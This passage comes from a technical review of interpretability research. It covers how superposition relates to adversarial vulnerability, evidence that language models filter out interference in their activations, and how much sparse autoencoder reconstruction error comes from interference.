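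To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how the inputs were correlated, because correlations limit which arrangements work well. They trained networks from different random seeds and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. They measured how similar two networks' geometries were by correlating their tables of cosines. The similarities below are for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and the transfer rates come from the same series of experiments.

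| Correlations in the data | Similarity of geometry | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes arranged in a cycle, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer therefore rose as the networks' geometry became more alike. But the data changed along with the geometry, so these averages can't fully separate their effects. Comparing pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data would help, since some of those pairs have more similar geometry than others.

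### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on other image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output and treated the ten readout vectors as the feature directions.

For each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t, they compared two lists with one number per class. One list contains v_c·(v_t − v_s), the effect on class c that the geometry predicts. The other contains estimates, based on the image gradients, of how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's logit. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the logit for ship and lowered the one for horse. They left out s and t because including them would have automatically raised the correlation between the lists.

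The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The overlap and accuracy figures come from separate sets of training runs.

| Dimensions before the output | Mean size of overlap | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
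| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the correlation fell as the layer got wider. This also happened with 100 classes (from 0.61 to 0.34) and with other architectures. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensionality of the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of this pattern would appear regardless of why the attacks worked. If an attack moves the activation before the output by Δh, the logit of class c changes by v_c·Δh. A successful attack has to move the activation at least partly along v_t − v_s, and two dimensions leave only one other independent direction. The two lists will therefore be similar even if the attack exploited a weakness many layers earlier.

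The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the interference explanation. Overlap between the classes fell by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest network still classified about 20% correctly under attack, and the widest 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue against the explanation that narrow networks are simply worse at everything. When they tested the networks on images with blur, noise and other common defects, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer got wider, much as it did on clean images. Accuracy under attack did not, so they conclude that a general lack of capacity isn't the cause. But the same figures suggest that overlap between the class readouts isn't the main cause in these networks either. Interference in earlier layers could still be the main cause,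 but the experiment didn't measure it. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Does making a network robust reduce its superposition?

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They say this could explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise (they affect many unrelated features at once) and why robust networks tend to have neurons that are easier to interpret. They also argue that if superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

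In the toy models, adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In a closer comparison of two models, the standard one had about twice as much feature overlap on average as the robust one.

Robust models were also often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis think some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others, which fits the example with classes A, B and C.

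They also studied a real network, using versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The true features of these networks are unknown, so they trained SAEs on the activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs had lower errors on more robust networks.

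Gorton and Lewis say they have no other explanation for the lower error, but one possibility is that robust training removes fine detail from the activations, so that most of their variation lies in fewer dimensions. Any compression method would then work better, even if just as many features overlapped. They could check this by compressing the same activations with principal component analysis, which uses only perpendicular directions.

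They also found that attacked images activated more latents than clean ones. In the last of the four stages they examined, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack with many steps, but only to 128 under a weaker one-step attack. Interference should increase the number of active latents, but attacked images also differ from the SAEs' training images, and an SAE may need more latents for any unfamiliar activation.

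Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also trained SAEs, but counted "effective features" instead of measuring the reconstruction error. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation of all latents over the whole dataset. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

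and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues measured how adversarial training changed the number of effective features in networks of several kinds and sizes, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the number to as much as twice the original when the networks had to distinguish only two classes, and lowered it by up to 60% when they had to distinguish ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up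 to four times as many.

They conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while a network short of capacity has to drop some. They also report results that don't fit this pattern, including networks that gained features under moderate adversarial training and lost them under stronger training.

### Why the measures can disagree

The two groups studied different tasks, which may account for some of the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to remove features on a task that demanding.

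The measures themselves also respond to different things:

| Measure | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Summed squared length of feature vectors per dimension (Gorton and Lewis, toy models) | More features, or longer vectors | Which features overlap |
| Average size of the cosine between class readouts (Stevinson and colleagues) | More overlap between classes | All features other than the classes |
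| SAE error with a fixed number of active latents (Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18) | Inputs that need more latents at once, or a poor SAE | How many different latents the dataset uses |
| Effective features per neuron (Bereska and colleagues) | Activation spread over more latents, or more evenly | The directions of the latents |

Neither measure for networks with unknown features quantifies overlap directly, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a standard network uses 30 of its 1,000 features on each image, and a robust one uses 8 of its 4,000. An SAE limited to 8 active latents will reconstruct the robust network's activations better, so the robust network has less superposition by Gorton and Lewis's measure. It has about four times as much by Bereska and colleagues' measure, if each network uses all its features equally.

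In this example, the robust network would have less interference on ordinary images because fewer features are active at once. But an attacker could combine more overlaps, because the limit ε√(d/m) grows with the total number of features. The total therefore matters more for adversarial vulnerability, provided that the latents correspond to real features. Bereska and colleagues warn that their count depends on the SAE's settings and is better suited to comparisons than to absolute numbers.

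They also estimated the effect of adversarial training from clean and attacked images together, and used stronger attacks on the networks trained against stronger attacks. If attacked images activate more latents, as Gorton and Lewis found, the count could rise because of changes in the images rather than in the network.

Even if robust networks have more features, superposition could still cause vulnerability. Adversarial training might rearrange the features so that fewer overlaps can add up, or change the network in ways unrelated to superposition. Bereska and colleagues' result rules out the simple prediction that robustness always comes with fewer features.

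### Dropping weak features

Reduced superposition could also be a side effect of adversarial training. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network stop representing features that small perturbations can disrupt. The network then has fewer features to represent, so it has less superposition.

Elimadi used the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent fragile ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at each of the four sparsity levels tested. A network with standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

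The set-up makes this result hard to avoid. The perturbations were a tenth as long as the average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of the input's length. At 90% sparsity, the perturbations were about 0.9 long, more than four times the largest value that a weak feature can take. An attack can therefore overwhelm a weak feature, while ignoring the feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to remove features.

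Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the network kept. But Elimadi counted a feature as dropped when its vector was shorter than 0.01, and rescaled the vectors before comparing them. The direction of such a short vector is probably weak evidence of how the network would have arranged the feature.

Still, the proposal weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments. If robust training removes fragile features because they are fragile, superposition will fall even if overlap did not contribute to the vulnerability. The experiments that change the number of dimensions or the sparsity don't have this problem, because they change superposition first and then measure vulnerability.

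### Fragile patterns in the data

Elimadi's distinction between robust and fragile features comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who offer the main rival explanation. They argue that images contain patterns that help predict the right class but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns because they work on ordinary images. An attack then succeeds by changing these patterns, even if no feature directions overlap.

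Their best-known experiment, as Gorton and Lewis summarise it, trained networks on images that had been adversarially perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled with that class. The networks learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes they targeted.

Gorton and Lewis reply that adversarial perturbations combine features that are useful in their own right. The formula for the toy classifier partly supports this, since the best attack usually adds real evidence for the target class along with the changes to unrelated classes. But with many overlapping features, the real evidence would be only a small part of the perturbation. A new network could learn from the rest only if its features overlapped in ways similar to the first network's. The transfer experiments show that correlated data can produce such similarities,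 at least in small networks.

The two explanations are compatible, because one is about patterns in the data and the other is about how a network represents them. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same pattern could be robust if a network represents it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, but fragile if it overlaps with them. Their toy task also shows that superposition can cause adversarial examples by itself. The evidence in the task defines the right answer, so no pattern is fragile in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, yet attacks succeeded whenever dimensions were scarce.

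For image classifiers, the evidence so far fits fragile patterns in the data at least as well as it fits superposition. Widening the last layer removes overlap between the classes but doesn't change the patterns in the data, and the vision transformers remained almost as vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis say they can't determine how much superposition contributes because they can't control it in a real network. The penalty that Miller and colleagues used to reduce overlap between SAE directions in Gemma 2 2B gives at least partial control. Measuring, on the same data, how easily small perturbations change the output of each of their four versions would show whether less overlap makes a trained network more robust. The strictest penalty also reduced the number of latents in use, so the comparison would have to separate the effect of less overlap from that of fewer features.

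## Whether networks filter out interference

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's output only if the errors it causes persist through every layer in between. Under superposition, suppressing such errors is useful even without an attack, because interference in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a ReLU removes small amounts of interference. If trained networks do something similar, their later layers should respond to a change in an activation only when it is large enough to resemble a feature.

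### How errors build up over layers

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network could compute new features in superposition over many layers. Their features are 0 or 1, and each layer combines them with logical operations such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A neuron can compute AND as ReLU(x + y − 1), the same function that detects word pairs.

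Suppose interference can shift any reading by up to 0.1 in either direction. The AND of a present and an absent feature should be 0 but can come out as 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.2, and the AND of two present features can come out as 0.8 instead of 1. If the next layer combines these results, its errors can reach 0.4, and one layer later they can reach 0.8, even without new interference. An absent feature can then have a higher reading than a present one. Hänni and colleagues warn that errors can grow exponentially with depth if nothing corrects them.

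Their solution is to put a correction layer after each computing layer. It rounds readings with pairs of ReLUs:

round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This gives 0 for any reading below 1/3 and 1 for any reading above 2/3. The full version also handles negative values and values up to 2. In the example, rounding after the first AND turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1, so the errors disappear before they can double again.

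The correction layer then has to write the features back along overlapping directions, which creates new interference. With k active features in m dimensions, the new error is about √(k/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. Random feature directions produce the same level of noise, so each correction returns the error to that level but never eliminates it. If few features are active at a time, a network of width m can use this correction to handle about m^1.5 features per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors, at almost any depth. For a width of 1,000, that is about 30,000 features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also say that accumulated errors limited an earlier construction to a single layer, and they offer another way to remove those errors.

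These results prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Rounding also suits only features that are fully on or off, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use features that vary in strength.

A filter of this kind has to be selective about direction. A push of length 1 along one feature's direction raises that feature's reading by 1, while a push of the same length split evenly between two perpendicular features raises each reading by only 0.71. If each feature has a separate threshold of 0.8, only the first push gets through. The split push would need a length of 1.13 to reach the threshold, 41% more than the 0.8 needed along a single feature. A random push of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions typically raises the most affected of 100,000 features by only about 0.14, so a random push would have to be about seven times as long as a push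 along a single feature to reach the threshold.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested these ideas on GPT-2 Small. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau.

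When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. If normalisation or saturation dampened any small change, artificial activations should have plateaus too, so this result counts against that explanation.

In a second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed real activations towards other real activations, as a rough substitute for feature directions, or towards random points. The model responded sooner to pushes towards real activations. Heimersheim has since become less confident in this result because of a follow-up, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Lee explains that the original directions came from subtracting the starting activation from the target, so each push also weakened the features already active. The directions of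 SAE latents had a larger effect than a better baseline in some SAEs and a smaller effect in others.

A commenter on the original report, Lawrence, argued that neither result requires superposition. A model that works well has to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real activations. If it reads information along particular directions, a random perturbation will usually change the activation very little along them, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that the argument explains why a good model should have plateaus, not how its layers produce them. Hänni and colleagues also describe the plateaus as only "weak evidence" of error correction.

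### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one real activation to another and measured how far the output had changed at 50 points along the way. They did this in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one example, the two activations came from the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Along the line between them, the output of the smallest Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activations lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them.

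When the measurement was repeated with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the boundaries became sharper during training and were also sharper in larger models. In untrained models, the output changed almost evenly along the line, so models learn the plateaus and the architecture alone doesn't produce them. The effect of size is harder to interpret because the larger models usually have more layers as well as more dimensions. OLMo-7B, for instance, has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B.

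Stable regions may be too large to come from a filter that corrects each feature separately. Janiak and colleagues found no sharp boundary between two sentences that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", and think the sentences probably lie in the same region. At least one feature should distinguish mist from dust, so rounding each feature would put the sentences in separate regions. Similar and dissimilar pairs of sentences differed less in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these models make more precise predictions.

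Janiak and colleagues also saw stable regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They do not say which version of Gemma they tried. This matters because the most detailed test of error correction so far used Gemma-2-9B as its main model.

### Activations built from SAE latents

If an activation is a sum of features, and later layers clean up each feature separately, any plausible sum of features should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by assembling artificial activations from SAE latents.

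They made simple artificial activations by replacing each active latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. For a structured version, they also matched the cosines between the strongest latent and the others. They first pushed real activations towards the artificial ones in up to 100 small steps and recorded where the final layer's output changed fastest.

| Target of the push | Average step at which the output changed fastest | Difference from real targets |
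|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured combination of latents | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Simple combination of latents | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The last column gives the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of steps, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. By this measure, the structured combinations are close to real activations. However, these pushes also subtract the starting activation, as in Heimersheim and Mendel's second experiment. The structured targets were closer to the starting points than the simple targets were, which accounts for part of their advantage.

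Giglemiani and colleagues then pushed the artificial activations in random directions. The structured combinations had weaker plateaus than real activations, and the simple combinations had even weaker ones. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction explained little of the difference.

This is evidence against the simplest kind of filter, which would remove interference from each feature independently. It could also mean that the latents are not the model's true features, or that the model stabilises only the combinations of features that occur in real text.

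### Pushing towards one feature or two

A plateau alone doesn't show that a network treats feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a test for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They predict that a network that computes in superposition will respond more readily to a push along one feature than to a push along a mixture of two, and they call this behaviour feature-specific error correction.

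They took the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of 30 five-token texts, and proceeded as follows:

1. Rotate the activation towards a direction d₁ without changing its length, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Take the median over the 30 texts.
2. Do the same for a second direction, d₂.
3. Set a threshold at half the maximum response along d₁ or d₂, whichever maximum is smaller. Record the angles α₁ and α₂ at which the two responses cross it.
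4. Rotate the activation towards mixtures of the two directions, cos φ·d₁ + sin φ·d₂, and record the angle α at which each mixture crosses the same threshold.

They measured the response near the end of the network because Shinkle and Heimersheim had found in 2025 that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement. That would make sense if each layer filtered out some of the change.

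To compare the mixtures with the single directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used two coordinates:

x = sin α cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α sin φ / sin α₂

Each coordinate is 1 when the corresponding direction crosses the threshold on its own. They then looked for the exponent p that best fits the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the curve is a circle. As p increases, it bulges outwards and approaches a square, which is what a separate threshold for each feature would produce. An even mixture has x = y, so the curve puts both at 2^(−1/p). Its distance from the origin is √2 times that:

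2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This is 1 for p = 2 and about 1.41 for a perfect filter. If each direction alone crosses the threshold at 20 degrees, an even mixture of them also crosses it at 20 degrees when p = 2, but at about 29 degrees when the filter is perfect.

### Why an exponent of 2 favours no direction

With p = 2, only the total length of the push matters once the two directions are on the same scale. Pushes that have the same effect then form a circle, which looks the same from every angle, so its shape doesn't distinguish d₁ and d₂ from any other directions.

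The same is true when there are more features than dimensions. With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squared projections onto all the feature directions. For three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, with equal weights, the squared projections of a push of length 1 add up to 1.5 whichever way it points. The largest single projection does vary with direction, from 1 along a feature down to 0.87.

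A sum of squares in m dimensions can be written as an m-by-m matrix, which has at most m perpendicular eigenvectors, so it can't make more than m feature directions more sensitive than the directions around them. Even with fewer features than dimensions, some features would be less sensitive than mixtures of others, unless all directions were equally sensitive. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore treat an exponent above 2 as a requirement for this kind of error correction.

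### The exponents in language models

They measured the exponent for three kinds of candidate features. The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, verb tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The SAE directions came from the 33 latents most active on a sample of web text. The third kind came from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that searches without labels for directions that change later activations as much as possible.

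One of the three controls used random directions, and another used the directions along which the activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The third and strictest control averaged the differences between randomly paired activations. These averages resemble contrastive directions, except that no concept separates the two sides of each pair.

The last column of the table, calculated from the mean exponent, shows how much further an even mixture has to go than a single direction.

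| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions clearly differ from the controls, while the interval for MELBO overlaps with all three controls. But the effect is small. With a perfect filter, the mixture would need a 41% larger angle to cross the threshold than each direction alone, and for the contrastive directions it needs one about 6% larger. If each direction alone crosses at 20 degrees, their exponent of 2.42 puts the mixture's crossing at about 21.

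When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts or the measure of response, and when they repeated the test in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

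### The toy-model check

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then applied their method to a small network with known features, based on a design by Vaintrob. The network receives two active features plus random noise and has to remove the noise. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Each neuron applies tanh³, which almost erases small inputs (0.3 becomes 0.02) but preserves about half of a larger one (1.5 becomes 0.74).

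The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, and was highest with the most features per neuron. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. If contrastive directions only roughly approximate the language models' true features, those features could therefore have exponents higher than 2.42.

This check shows that the method can detect a filter. It provides little evidence about whether training produces one, because the researchers used random weights and adjusted only two scaling factors.

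In the toy model, the formula that fit pairs of features did not extend to many features at once. With 8,192 features, pushes along single features crossed the threshold at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of two at 4.70, and random directions at 5.93. The mixture's distance fits the pair's exponent of 2.91. But by the same formula, a push spread randomly over all the features should have needed about 3.5 times the distance of a single feature, and it needed only 1.4 times. Interference in a real network also comes from many features at once, so an exponent measured on pairs may overstate how well the network filters it.

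### Other reasons for a high exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only directions that do not overlap. They discarded pairs with a cosine above 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would have distorted them, and made the remaining pairs exactly perpendicular. The experiment therefore tests for a filter that superposition would need, but not for superposition itself. In a post about the paper, they call their result the first evidence of such a filter in language models, and therefore of computation in superposition. The evidence for computation in superposition is weaker, since a network could also benefit from suppressing small changes unrelated to overlap.

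They suggest two alternatives. Training may make a network robust in general, and the plateaus may have no connection to interference. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back towards it. Such a network would correct errors without any list of feature directions. The manifold explanation would also fit the weaker plateaus that Giglemiani and colleagues found around artificial combinations of latents.

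The existing data could be used to test the manifold explanation. If later layers pull activations back towards familiar combinations, the exponent should be higher for concepts that rarely occur together in text, such as Japanese and Haskell, than for concepts that combine freely, such as gender and verb tense. A filter with a separate threshold for each feature would give similar exponents for both kinds of pair.

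A network without any filter can also give an exponent above 2 for an individual pair. Suppose all the later layers are linear, and the changes that d₁ and d₂ cause at the end of the network point in slightly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.11. The two changes then partly cancel, and an even mixture has to go 6% further to cross the threshold, as it would with an exponent of 2.42. With a cosine of +0.11, the mixture would cross sooner and the exponent would be below 2. These deviations should roughly balance out over many pairs, which is presumably why the controls are close to 2. Measuring mixtures of d₁ with −d₂ as well would distinguish a filter from cancellation, because a filter would make both mixtures go further before crossing the threshold, while cancellation would do this to only one and make the other cross sooner.

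The pushes may also be so large that the test shows how the network responds to unusually strong features more than how it removes ordinary interference. In a comment on related experiments with Qwen3, Ferreira da Silva reports that steering from English to Mandarin worked best at about 20 degrees, close to the peak of the response. Suppose an activation consists of 100 equally strong and nearly perpendicular features. It is then about ten times as long as a single feature's contribution, so even a 10-degree rotation adds 1.7 times a feature's normal strength. Ordinary interference from 100 active features in 1,024 dimensions would be about 0.3 times a feature's normal strength.

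### Whether a high exponent identifies features

If features were the only directions with exponents above 2, researchers could find them without labelled examples by searching for directions with high exponents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but the search produced directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

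A later experiment raises doubts about whether features must have high exponents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns each token a direction inside the model. They used 100 pairs of Chinese tokens in Qwen3.6-27B. The J-lens directions did not appear to be privileged, while contrastive directions in the same model did. Since J-lens otherwise seems to work well, Ferreira da Silva says the result lowered their confidence in J-lens and in their own test.

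### Finding the filter itself

None of these experiments examines what happens inside the layers between the push and the measurement. To observe the filter directly, researchers would have to find individual neurons whose nonlinearity removes interference, for instance because a negative bias keeps them off until a feature is clearly present.

Some indirect evidence suggests that some neurons filter out interference. The early layers of Pythia have suitable negative biases, but they would need these to detect word pairs anyway. In the word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, which was trained on real text but is not a language model, a ReLU with a negative bias suppressed false responses.

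*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds a related effect in five of seven major families of open models, where layers partly correct what the previous layer added. The effect emerges during pretraining, is strongest on punctuation and numbers, and acts on a small part of the activation space. The paper proposes that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. Some of the removed features could result from interference, but others might be plausible candidates that the context ruled out.

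If a trained network filters out interference with the rounding function that Hänni and colleagues use in their construction, its weights should contain pairs of neurons that read the same direction with different biases and write their results with opposite signs. A network might filter interference in some other way, so failing to find such pairs would not rule out filtering.

A more general test could start from a neuron that responds to one known feature, such as the French neuron in Pythia. On English text, its input before the nonlinearity is

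b + Σⱼ (v·wⱼ)fⱼ

where b is the bias, v is the direction the neuron reads, and the sum runs over the features active in the text. If the bias is there to filter interference, the sum should rise and fall with the overlaps between v and the active features, but rarely get past the threshold. Raising the bias slightly should then cause false responses, first on the texts with the largest sums, and make the model's predictions worse. If the threshold serves only to weigh up evidence for French, the first false responses should instead come from English texts with French names and loanwords.

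## Whether sparse autoencoder error is interference

A version of the filtering problem also applies to SAEs, because an SAE has to identify the active features from an activation in which their directions may overlap. SAE errors are large, and they are easy to measure because the output should equal the input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. With an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Whether this error is evidence of superposition depends on how much of it comes from overlap.

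### Where interference enters the error

Interference arises only when something reads features from an activation. An activation that is exactly a sum of feature directions contains no interference, however much the directions overlap. In an SAE, the encoder reads the features, and any misreading becomes an error in the reconstruction. SAE error also comes from features missing from the dictionary, dictionary directions that are slightly wrong, and anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

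Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, each with a value of 1, whose unit directions w₁ and w₂ have a cosine of 0.3. The SAE's dictionary contains exactly these two directions. If the encoder computes each feature's value as the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, with no bias, it gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for both, and the reconstruction is 1.3 times the activation. The activation has a length of √2.6, or about 1.61, so the error has a length of 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. All of this error is interference, because the dictionary isn't missing either feature.

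Yet a linear map predicts the error exactly, including when only the first feature is active. In that case, the readings are 1 and 0.3, and the reconstruction contains an extra 0.3w₂.

A bias of −0.3 corrects the readings when both features are active, but a lone feature then reads as 0.7 instead of 1. The error now depends on whether the other feature is also active, and no linear map captures that dependence completely. If the features are active independently of each other, the best linear map accounts for 52% of the error's variance when each is active half the time, and 87% when each is active 10% of the time.

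An SAE's reconstruction is a linear function of the activation, plus a constant, as long as the same latents stay active. Interference therefore produces mostly linear error if it only changes the values of active latents, and nonlinear error if it switches latents on or off.

Most SAEs have separate weights for encoding and decoding, so the encoder could learn reading directions that cancel the overlap between these two features. But when there are more features than dimensions, no set of reading directions can cancel every overlap.

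An encoder can do better by comparing its readings with one another. In the example, where both readings are 1.3, it could repeatedly estimate each feature as its original reading minus 0.3 times the current estimate of the other feature. Starting from 1.3, both estimates go to 0.91, 1.03 and 0.99, and settle at 1. For a lone feature, the same procedure settles at 1 and 0. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes this kind of inference as "explaining away", because evidence for one feature counts for less once other active features account for it.

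A standard SAE encoder doesn't do this. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that it computes all the latents in a single pass, which saves computation but loses some precision. This loss is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best sparse code for every activation.

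In theory, the gap can be large. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the best code for each input, needs a width proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that even a nonlinear encoder fully recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. However, its model of an SAE has no bias, which is one of the ways a real encoder suppresses small false readings.

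The different sources of error should respond differently to changes in the SAE:

| Source of error | Can a linear map predict it? | Effect of a larger dictionary | Effect of a better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Well if they avoid the learned directions, poorly if they overlap with them | Falls | Little change |
| Structure that is not a sparse sum | Depends on the structure | Little change | Little change |
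| Interference that changes the values of active latents | Mostly | May rise | Falls |
| Interference that switches latents on or off | Poorly | May rise | Falls |

### How much of the error is linear

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear maps to 150,000 of them and tested the maps on the rest. Depending on the SAE, a linear map of the activation explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector. Another explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

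The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage is not the whole explanation. If it were, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation. The cosine between them was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues define nonlinear error as the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor the linear map explains. They compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active latents. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger SAEs had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. They attribute the part of the linear error that shrinks with size to missing features that a larger dictionary would include. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that some linear error would remain even in very large SAEs. In other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, although they had fewer SAEs to compare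 there.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives further evidence that missing features account for part of the linear error. It compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs had less error, and a linear map predicted a smaller share of it. The general SAEs apparently left out features that the specialised ones could learn.

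Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear error of one existing SAE. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn. The differences are small, so nonlinear error may still contain many such features.

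### What the nonlinear part contains

Engels and colleagues suggest that nonlinear error comes mostly from "introduced error", meaning mistakes in the values and directions of features the SAE learned. Interference in the encoder is one form of introduced error. They assume that a linear map can't predict any introduced error, but the example with two features shows that it sometimes can. They acknowledge that their method would underestimate introduced error in that case.

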